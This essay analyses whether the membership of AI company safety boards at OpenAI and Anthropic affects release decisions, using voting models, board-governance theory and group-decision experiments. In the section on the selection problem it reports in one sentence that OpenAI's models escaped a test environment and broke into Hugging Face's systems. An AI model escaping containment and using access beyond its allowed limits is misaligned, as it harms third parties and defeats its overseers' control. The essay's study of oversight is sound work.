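# Does the makeup of AI lab safety boards change what they decide?

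## What safety boards are and how their makeup could matter

A safety board is any body that oversees the safety of a company's products. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers boards of directors, their committees, trusts, internal review groups and outside councils. The most important issue they consider is the deployment decision, which is a choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw an AI system, including its use inside the company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, each have several such bodies.

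Both companies point to the people on these bodies as a reason for confidence. OpenAI (2024) announced that it was strengthening its governance "with expertise in AI safety and alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes the members of its oversight trust as financially disinterested and as expert in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Both statements rest on the assumption that a body's makeup, meaning who sits on it, affects what it decides.

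Would two committees with the same power to stop a release decide differently if their members had different backgrounds? Suppose both receive the same test report on a new model. The model helped an untrained user break into a secured network in 4 of 50 trials, and a filter that engineers added later stopped three of those four attempts. One committee has two computer-security researchers and three people with no connection to the company. The other has five former executives, two of whom own businesses that buy the company's products.

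The two committees might still reach the same decision, because both may rely on the same managers to explain what the four failures mean, or because a competitor may have released a similar model the week before. A difference of opinion has no effect unless the committee sees the report in time, has the power to act on it, and still exists after using that power once or twice.

### Five kinds of safety board

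A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or block something. A body without one can only advise.

A board of directors has the widest decision rights, since it hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic explained in its 2023 account of its own structure that stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect the directors and can remove or sue them, which pushes directors to put the stockholders' financial interests first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both altered this arrangement. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also controls OpenAI's business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, has pointed out that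 only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them.

A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board makes responsible for a subject. The board chooses the members and can normally replace them or take back the responsibility. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but its powers also rest on the terms under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Those terms allow the committee to require safeguards, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026) described this as a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, but added that OpenAI had not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell what the right covers.

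Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no vote on whether a model is released, but it can replace directors whose decisions it dislikes. It holds a special class of stock that has no economic value and carries the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It also receives notice of certain major corporate actions and advises the board and management. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic has said that they do so in consultation with the company. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic (2026) completed its public share offering on November 20, and under the terms it had filed, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which exclude the election of the directors the trust chooses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic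 Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

An internal review group consists of employees whom management appoints and can reassign or dismiss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works under the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. People in such a group are likely to see more raw test data than any director, and the company whose product they are judging pays their salaries.

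Members of an outside council have their main jobs elsewhere, and the company invites them and can stop inviting them. When OpenAI introduced such a group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Even people inside a company may address bodies with very different powers as if they had the same role. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026) to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, and told all three that they held oversight responsibility for safety. Of these, only the committee has a published power to halt a release.

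The table lists the main bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. The trust's membership comes from Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The membership of Anthropic's board comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the company's certificate of incorporation. The safety committee's list combines the four names in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) with one that the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. The well-being council's size is from its launch, as reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*.

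| Body | Members | Who appoints them | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group board | Nine: the chief executive, and eight people from technology, finance, law, medicine and the military | OpenAI Foundation | Run the company; hire and dismiss executives |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Five: two AI safety researchers, a technology executive, a retired general, a former corporate lawyer | OpenAI Foundation board | Require safeguards; delay or halt a release |
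| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Company staff | OpenAI management | Judge danger thresholds and safeguards |
| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight: specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction | OpenAI | Advise |
| Anthropic board | Seven seats, one vacant in October: two founders, one director whom investors elected, three current or former executives of other companies | The trust elects four, stockholders three | Run the company; hire and dismiss executives |
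| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four, with one vacancy: the heads of a global health charity and a security think tank, a former central banker, an astrophysicist | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elect and remove a board majority; advise |

### The features of makeup

Companies use "independent" to mean several things. Formal independence means meeting the legal or stock-exchange definition of an outside director, usually by not being an employee or a major business partner. These definitions leave much to discretion. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but Not For Private Gain notes that the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director. Anthropic has told investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a status that exempts a company from having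 a majority of independent directors.

Financial independence means having no pay, shares or business that depends on the decision. A director can meet the formal definition of independence without being financially independent. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, would join both OpenAI boards. Not For Private Gain observed that each runs a company that is a significant enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became an Anthropic trustee, Anthropic (2026) said that its trustees hold no equity in the company.

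A rule against holding equity does not ensure social independence, meaning that members have no close personal or professional ties to the managers they oversee. Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist who became a trustee in October 2026, had earlier helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty obtain access to Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). That tie is mild, and nobody has shown that it affected anything. Overlapping board seats are a more serious concern. Fortune (2025) reported that every member of OpenAI's safety committee except its chair, Kolter, also sat on the OpenAI board. Those three are also directors of the company, so when they review a release for the Foundation, they are reviewing a business they help run.

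Domain expertise is trained knowledge of the hazard under review, not general eminence or business experience. Bernanke won his Nobel Prize for work on banks and financial crises, which is relevant to how AI may affect an economy but hardly relevant to whether a particular model can break into a network. Mowshowitz meant this sort of gap when he called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Other experience is partly relevant. Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust elected to Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He has experience releasing risky products under regulation, though medicines are a different kind of product from AI models.

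People with expertise are also less likely to be socially independent, because many of those who understand advanced AI models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

Demographic diversity means differences among members in sex, ethnicity, age or nationality, while diversity of opinion means differences in what members believed before the discussion began. An outsider cannot infer one from the other. For example, all four of Anthropic's trustees in October 2026 were men, and they came from four unrelated fields, but neither fact shows whether they would disagree about a release. Members' prior opinions seldom become public, but Christiano published his. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*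 (Christiano, 2026) records his view that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. Whether he widened the range of opinion on the committee depends on what the other four members believed, and they have published nothing comparable.

A board's size can affect its decisions even when its members' expertise and independence stay the same. On a board of seven, the four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects can outvote the other three. But one of those four seats was vacant in October 2026, and under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties. If the three remaining trust-elected directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have been the pivotal member, meaning that a change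 in his vote would have changed the outcome.

### What counts as a changed decision

A safety board can change a decision by blocking a release, delaying it, adding a safeguard, or limiting it to fewer users or functions. It can also deter managers from making proposals they expect it to refuse.

Delays are the clearest documented effect of safety boards so far. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that many other times the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers had delayed the model. Counting formal votes would miss those delays, as well as small effects of advice. For example, OpenAI reported that individual members of its well-being council helped it choose which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of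 the messages parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress.

It is often hard to tell whether a safety board changed a lab's decision. In August 2026 OpenAI took steps to slow its training runs while it strengthened safeguards for Astra, a model in development that had advanced hacking abilities. Safety boards exist to produce outcomes like this, but there is no public evidence on whether OpenAI's safety committee asked for the slowdown, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Even where a committee's role is certain, its makeup may have made no difference. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a model, but any five attentive people with the same power might have asked for the same two delays.

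Outsiders can hardly see the proposals that managers never make because they expect the safety board to refuse them. For example, managers at one company might consider ten releases in a year, know that their board would refuse three, and drop or rework those three before any meeting. The board then approves all seven that it sees. At a second company, the board approves whatever it receives, and it receives all ten. Both boards have approved every proposal they saw, although the first prevented three risky releases. Kolter's statement that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority is ambiguous in a similar way. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for things that were easy to grant. Internal drafts, emails and testimony could settle such questions, but companies rarely release them.

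### The selection problem

Companies choose board members, and candidates choose whether to accept, for reasons that may also affect the board's later decisions. Because of this selection problem, a correlation between a board's makeup and its decisions may reflect those reasons rather than any effect of the members themselves.

Christiano's appointment is a good example. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18 it announced new safeguards and slower training. Christiano joined in September, and Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the timing pointed, given the criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. If OpenAI releases its next models more cautiously, the break-in could have caused both the caution and the appointment,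 though an observer might credit Christiano. A deadline may also have prompted the appointment. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists terms that gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board, and Kolter was the only one before Christiano joined. Christiano also had to choose to join. He wrote that he did so because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and he might have refused a company that he thought could not be influenced.

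Researchers have tried to get around this problem in several ways, none of which involves an AI company. Mathematical models of committees show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how far one biased member can shift a vote, but not whether real directors fit those assumptions. Experiments that place people in groups at random remove the selection problem, but their subjects usually have no career, shares or friendships at stake. Studies of company boards involve real stakes and very large samples, but the selection problem remains in full. They also measure outcomes such as profits or accounting fraud, which are quite different from the release of a dangerous product.

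Public panels that review medicines come closer to the two imaginary committees, since every member hears the same evidence and the record shows how each one voted. But these panels have no chief executive with an interest in the result. Inquiries into accidents in other industries can establish who knew what and when, in more detail than any data set, but they happen only after a failure, so they leave out boards that prevented one.

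The most direct evidence on the question is the AI companies' own record, but it covers only a handful of bodies over a few years. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, their critics or court testimony. Kolter testified about two delays, but the public still doesn't know when they happened or why.

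## What models of committees predict

Mathematical models of committees predict when changing the members would change a decision, which helps identify what to look for in the evidence. In models of voting, members are trying to find the right answer. Models of company boards add a chief executive who prefers not to have his decisions checked, and who influences both who sits on the board and what information it receives.

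### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In it, a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and judges independently of the others. Condorcet showed that, under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches certainty.

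A committee of five reaches the right answer when three, four or five of its members are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five members are right. If p is 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. The majority is therefore wrong about one time in six, compared with three times in ten for each member.

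Besides competent members, the theorem requires, among other things, that members share the same goal, hold separate pieces of information and vote for what they believe (*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, 2025). Independence is arguably the most consequential of these assumptions to relax, according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). It readily fails in a release decision, because all five members usually read the same briefing, written by the managers who propose the release. A secret ballot does not help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence one another still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence.

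Suppose one briefing in five is misleading, perhaps because the testers never tried the method an attacker would use. After a misleading briefing, each member is right with probability 0.3, and the majority with probability 0.163. Across all briefings, the committee is right with probability 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163, or 0.702.

With five members, most of the loss comes from members being wrong more often. The average member is now right with probability 0.62, and a majority of five independent people of that ability would be right with probability only 0.717. The shared briefing matters more as the committee grows. A majority of 101 independent people at 0.62 would be right with probability of about 0.99, but a committee that shares its briefings cannot exceed 0.8 at any size. Going from five members to nine raises that committee's probability of being right only from 0.702 to 0.741. *A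 model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves the general result that as a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

A company could improve the committee's members or improve what they read. The table compares the two.

| Committee of five | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| No misleading briefings, members right with probability 0.7 | 0.837 |
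| One briefing in five misleads | 0.702 |
| The same, but members are right with probability 0.8 on sound briefings | 0.786 |
| The same, but only one briefing in ten misleads | 0.770 |
| One in five misleads, but members never misread a sound briefing | 0.833 |

In this calculation, better members help slightly more than better briefings, but it assumes that greater skill doesn't make members more likely to fall for a misleading briefing. Dietrich and List define competence differently, as the chance of reading the evidence the way an ideal reader would. An ideal reader who has only the briefing is always fooled by a misleading one, so in those cases more skilled members are more likely to be wrong. On their definition, raising competence to 0.8 gives the board a 0.765 chance of deciding correctly, just below the 0.770 from halving the share of misleading briefings. Even perfect readers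 reach only 0.8.

The ranking therefore depends on what experts do with a briefing. A computer-security researcher improves the briefing itself by noticing that a test is missing and asking for it, but not by only interpreting the supplied results more accurately. The theorem predicts that domain expertise will change decisions most on bodies that can question how the evidence was produced, and much less on those that receive a finished summary.

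The model can also be used to judge how reliable a vote is. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), when members are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends only on each member's competence and the margin. If each member is right with probability 0.7, a 3–2 majority is also right with probability 0.7, no better than one member alone, while a 5–0 majority is right with probability 0.986. If one briefing in five is misleading, the probability for a 5–0 vote falls to 0.79, because a misleading briefing shared by all members can also produce a unanimous vote.

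A unanimous vote is even weaker evidence of safety if management may control the votes. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, models the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. In his explanation, a court under someone else's control always convicts unanimously, so a single dissent shows that the judges were free. Applied to five committee members who are each right with probability 0.7, his formula implies that a 4–1 vote for release is better evidence of safety than a 5–0 vote if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that management controls all five votes. The threshold is so low because five free members would all wrongly approve an unsafe model only about once in 400 times. Real boards often talk until they agree, so their unanimous votes are not in themselves a sign of control, but they are weak evidence that several people separately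 judged a release to be safe.

A deadline, like a misleading briefing, is a shared influence that can make every member less careful at the same time. If it lowers each member's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.6, the committee's chance under the theorem falls from 0.837 to 0.683. A rival's release can lead members to answer different questions. One may be asking whether the model is safe, and another whether withholding it does any good when a similar one is already on sale. They can agree on every fact and still vote differently, and the theorem can't be used to determine which of them is right.

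### When one member changes the outcome

Suppose a committee of four can halt a release, and a member who would have allowed it is replaced by one who would vote to halt it. Whether the new member is pivotal, meaning that their vote changes the outcome, depends on the other three members and on the voting rule. The last column of the table assumes that each of the other three would independently vote to halt with probability 0.2.

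| Votes needed to halt the release | The successor changes the outcome if | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| One (any single member has a veto) | None of the other three would halt it | 0.512 |
| Two (a tie halts the release) | Exactly one of them would | 0.384 |
| Three (majority) | Exactly two of them would | 0.096 |
| Four (unanimity) | All three would | 0.008 |

The same appointment changes the result about half the time under a single-member veto, one time in ten under majority rule, and almost never if all four must agree to halt. "Unanimity" can also mean that all four must *approve* a release, which gives each member a veto. A cautious newcomer with a veto has the most effect when the other members are relaxed about the risk, but under majority rule the newcomer needs two colleagues who already share the concern to halt a release.

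The chance of being pivotal also helps determine how much an expert adds. In the committee of five independent members who are each right with probability 0.7, the other four split evenly 26% of the time. Replacing one member with an expert who is right with probability 0.9 raises the committee's accuracy by 0.2 × 0.26, from 0.837 to 0.890. Spreading ability unevenly can have a similar effect. Three members at 0.9 and two at 0.4 still average 0.7, but their majority is right with probability 0.889. *More, better or different?* (2024) warns against reading such results as a case for variety in itself. The gain comes from having enough better-than-average members to outvote the weak ones.

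These calculations leave out discussion among members. A new member who persuades two colleagues can affect a decision without ever casting the deciding vote, and experiments on how groups share information test that possibility. Based on votes alone, the models predict that changing one member will alter outcomes on closely divided bodies, or where one or two people can block a decision, but will seldom do so where votes are lopsided. Recorded votes from public panels allow a direct test of this prediction.

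Condorcet's model treats a wrongful release and a needless delay as equally bad, but releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm. A committee can reduce that risk by letting fewer votes halt a release. With five independent members who are each right 70% of the time, majority rule lets through 16% of unsafe models and halts 16% of safe ones. If two votes are enough to halt, the committee lets through only 3% of unsafe models but halts 47% of safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough, though the additional halts would give managers with deadlines many more reasons to resent the committee.

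A veto can also work less well than this arithmetic implies, because members may consider when their votes matter. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict. They found that this rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. The same reasoning applies to a release that all four members must approve. Suppose a member has private doubts, but knows that her refusal matters only if the other three approve. If their approval reflects three favourable private assessments, these outweigh her one unfavourable assessment. With members who are right 70% of the time, and even odds at the start, the model is safe with probability 0.84. If she requires only 80%, she approves despite her doubts. But if the others reason the same way, their approvals no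 longer reliably reflect favourable private assessments, and an unsafe model can pass even when several members have private doubts.

*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* treats this result as a warning to anyone who raises a voting threshold to avoid the more serious error. The warning does not apply when members take the harm seriously enough. In the example above, a member who wanted 95% confidence before a release would still refuse. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defended unanimity by adding two features of real juries to the model, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. A safety committee has close equivalents, since its members can discuss their doubts and can postpone a decision until more tests are done. A hard deadline rules out postponement and leaves much less time for discussion.

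### Chief executives who bargain for less independent boards

The voting models take the members as given. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how those members come to be there. Their model has four steps:

1. The company does well or badly, and the board revises its opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. The board either dismisses him or bargains with him over his pay and over who will fill vacant board seats.
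3. The board decides whether to investigate his ability further. Investigation costs the directors effort, and more independent directors are more willing to make it.
4. If the board learns something bad, it can replace him.

The chief executive wants to keep his job, so he prefers a board that is less likely to investigate. His bargaining power comes from how able he seems compared with possible replacements. After a run of success he looks hard to replace, and he can ask for more money, a friendlier board, or both.

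*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why boards concede independence more readily than higher pay. Directors think their board is already about as independent as it should be, and near that best point a small change does little damage. Suppose the damage equals 100 times the square of the change, with independence measured from 0 to 1. A change of 0.1 then does 1 unit of damage and a change of 0.2 does 4, whereas every extra dollar of salary costs the board a full dollar. A small loss of independence is therefore the less damaging concession, and the board can make it again at the next vacancy.

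The model predicts that boards add independent directors after poor performance, that boards become less independent during a chief executive's tenure, and that a chief executive's dismissal depends more on performance when the board is more independent. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) reported strong support for all three predictions in the company studies available by then. The model also shows how the selection problem could arise, since past performance shapes the board that researchers later credit or blame for what the company does.

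"Performance" in this model means profits, which is its most important difference from a release decision. A chief executive who doubles revenue gains bargaining power even if the company's safety record has not improved, and he could gain more if rivals are eager to hire him. Oversight of an AI company could therefore weaken just as its products spread, even if no one acts in bad faith. The model predicts that independent members will join after public failures and lose influence after commercial success. Christiano's appointment after the Hugging Face break-in fits that prediction, but OpenAI's legal deadline would explain it equally well.

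Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to take the choice of directors out of this bargain by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation choose most or all of them. Board independence should not fall when the company does well if these arrangements work. If they have only moved the bargaining to the choice of trustees and Foundation directors, that should show in who gets those positions.

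Adams and colleagues describe two other models, which deal with how a board behaves once its members are in place. In Warther's model, each director privately learns something about the chief executive, and a director who reports bad news risks losing the seat if most colleagues disagree. Directors who could reach the right decision by pooling what they know may each stay silent, so protection from removal can matter even on a board of experts. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues consider a chief executive who knows how good a project is, but whose board does not. If the board dismisses him only for failing to launch anything, he has a reason to launch a bad project. An AI company's managers would have the same incentive if their board judged them by whether they keep pace with rivals.

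### Managers who tell a tougher board less

Adams and Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) that independence may also reduce what a board knows. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, where monitoring means trying to impose its own choice of project. The board does both better when it has good information, and it depends on him for much of that information.

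He therefore weighs two effects before he tells the board anything. Better information brings him better advice, which he likes. It also makes the board more likely to overrule him, and he values control. He shares what he knows if:

gain from better advice ≥ increase in the chance of being overruled × net loss from being overruled

The loss is "net" because, if the board is going to overrule him anyway, he would rather it made an informed choice. Suppose better advice is worth 10 to him and being overruled is a loss of 100. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of being overruled by 5 percentage points, so the expected loss is 5, which is less than 10, and he talks. With a tough board, it raises the chance by 20 points, so the expected loss is 20 and he says nothing. In the model, he stops sharing information altogether once the board's independence exceeds an exact level.

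The owners might therefore prefer a friendlier board. If the chief executive cares little about control, they can choose a fully independent board, because he will share information anyway. If he cares more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough that he still shares it. If he cares a great deal, they may give up on disclosure and choose the toughest board available. They won't do this if his information advantage is large enough, because a tough but uninformed board is then worth too little. Managers of an AI company probably have a large advantage, since their staff build the model and run most of the tests.

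The model may not justify a friendly safety board at an AI company, for two reasons. First, a friendly board hears more but intervenes less, because independence in the model means willingness to intervene. Second, Adams and Ferreira look for the board that is best for shareholders, but a dangerous release may harm people who own no shares. Counting that harm would raise the value both of hearing about a danger and of stopping it, so the model does not show which kind of board would protect the public better.

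A company can also make the model's assumption about information less true. Adams and Ferreira set aside the idea that a board could punish a manager for withholding information, because outside directors may not know what to ask for. A safety committee has less of this problem, since it can demand the results of a fixed list of tests before every release and include people who know which tests are missing. It could also hear directly from the company's testers or from outside laboratories. As a board learns more without the chief executive's help, it is harmed less when he withholds information, and the case for full independence grows stronger.

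Another remedy is to separate advising from monitoring. Some European companies have one board that manages and another that supervises. In the model, a chief executive can speak freely to his advisers if they don't also monitor him, but the supervisors then miss anything he tells only the advisers. Adams and Ferreira find that a single board can reach the best possible outcome for shareholders more often than two boards.

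The friendly-boards model predicts that managers will volunteer less information to a body as it becomes more independent, if it still relies on them for information. It also predicts that the effect will shrink if the body gets test results from elsewhere. These predictions are hard to check because outsiders rarely see what managers chose not to mention. Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee often asked for more information before a final review. This is consistent with managers volunteering less, but a careful committee would ask questions even if managers held nothing back. Better evidence would be a record of what managers knew, when they knew it, and when each body found out.

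## Experiments on groups and panels with randomly assigned members

Experiments can show whether a member with one vote can change a decision by persuading the others, which the voting models leave out. Assigning members at random avoids the selection problem, because the groups then differ on average only in the makeup that the researchers varied. In some of these experiments, volunteers in laboratories decided imaginary cases. Others use real courts and universities that fill their panels by lot, or nearly so.

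### Facts that only one member knows

One reason to appoint people from different fields is that each knows things the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups use such knowledge by asking groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight attractive attributes against four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read everything about the candidates. In the others, each member read about only two of A's strengths but all four of his weaknesses, so most members began by preferring someone else. Together, the four members still knew all of A's strengths, so they could have discovered that he was the best candidate by sharing what they had read.

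Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In groups whose members had read mostly good things about B, discussion increased the share who mistakenly preferred B from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus explained this partly by the probability that a fact gets mentioned at all. If each of four members has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 0.76 probability (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 0.3 probability. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which works against a candidate whom few members prefer at the start.

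Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, listed seven later studies that reproduced this result and then reproduced it themselves. They also noted that researchers had so far had little success in helping groups do better.

A safety committee could fail in the same way. Suppose its one security researcher knows of an attack technique that the company's testers never tried. The other four members have all read the same briefing, which doesn't mention the technique, and they spend the meeting discussing its contents. Her expertise then doesn't affect the decision, even though the committee had the knowledge it needed.

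### Disagreement and devil's advocates

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start. They divided the information in some groups so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. These groups chose A less often than groups that started out leaning towards B (12% against 24%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected the idea was right but the test was weak, because reading different information had not reliably made the students disagree. They asked people to choose an airline pilot from four candidates and recorded each person's private preference before putting them into 135 groups of three.

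| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Share choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same inferior candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, but nobody prefers the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member has all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Having one dissenter in a group of three helped as much as having three members with different preferences.

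The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain. Twelve of the 46 groups with such disagreement succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 groups whose members agreed, a difference that only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The benefit of having one member who was right was larger, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not randomly assign who would prefer the best candidate on incomplete evidence, so the people who did may have been better at judging or arguing.

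Lone dissenters did far worse in Stasser and Titus's earlier experiment. In 25 groups, three members initially preferred the same candidate and one preferred another, and the lone member's choice never won. All seven groups that chose candidate A despite information being divided among their members had started with at least two members who favoured him.

Part of the difference may be that two people are easier to persuade than three. The instructions also differed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best and entered those who chose him in a prize draw. People who think a question has a right answer have a reason to ask a dissenter for evidence, but those who think it is a matter of preference may just go with the majority. Release decisions involve both kinds of question, since engineers can test whether a filter stops an attack but not how much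 remaining risk is acceptable. These experiments suggest that a lone expert would have a better chance of persuading colleagues about the filter than about the acceptable risk.

A company might ask a board member to play devil's advocate and argue against each release, hoping to get the benefits of disagreement without appointing anyone who disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned and sincere dissent in experiments published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one design. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and read arguments that appeared to come from other people but had all been written in advance by the researchers. Some participants learned that one person sincerely favoured high compensation, while others read the same arguments but learned that the experimenter had asked this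 person to play devil's advocate.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In a further experiment, sincere dissent also improved the number and quality of people's proposed solutions more than devil's advocacy did. But these participants were responding to messages, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to people who argue face to face. They also cite reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. These findings are compatible, since an assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

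When no one dissents, discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous statements, and opinions within each group grew more alike. No group mixed people from the two cities, so the study can't show how much one opponent would have restrained the others.

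A common explanation for group polarization is that members who lean the same way do so for different reasons, and they learn each other's reasons in discussion. Five committee members who each think a release is probably safe could therefore finish a meeting more confident than any of them was at the start, without seeing any new test results. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which groups that began with some disagreement polarized less, were less overconfident and were less prone to underestimate risks.

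### Juries

Mock juries more closely resemble a committee whose members have all seen the same evidence. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers assembled 29 six-person juries in Michigan, mostly from people who had reported for jury duty. Fourteen were all white, and 15 had four white and two Black members. All the juries watched a summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault.

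The mixed juries mentioned an average of 30.5 facts of the case and made 4.1 factual errors, compared with 25.9 facts and 7.3 errors for the all-white juries. White jurors accounted for most of the difference, because they raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when Black jurors were present. In private ballots before any discussion of the case, 34% of the white members of mixed juries favoured conviction, compared with 51% of the members of all-white juries.

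A member can therefore affect colleagues just by being present. But Sommers attributes this to white jurors' wish to avoid prejudice, and it isn't clear that directors would react similarly to a colleague with technical knowledge. They might read a test report more carefully if a security researcher will be at the meeting, or they might leave the reading to her.

Only one of the 29 juries convicted, so Sommers couldn't tell whether better discussion led to different verdicts. Bergold and Margaret Kovera (2022) tested this with 433 members of the public, who saw either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Racially diverse juries again discussed the evidence at a more advanced level. But they were no better at distinguishing the strong case from the weak one in their verdicts, because the other juries also followed the evidence.

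*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analyses the largest of these experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 mock juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish a company for causing an injury. People of colour generally preferred harsher punishments than white jurors did, and jurors in both groups privately preferred harsher punishments when their jury included more people of colour. But juries with more people of colour did not reach harsher verdicts than all-white juries.

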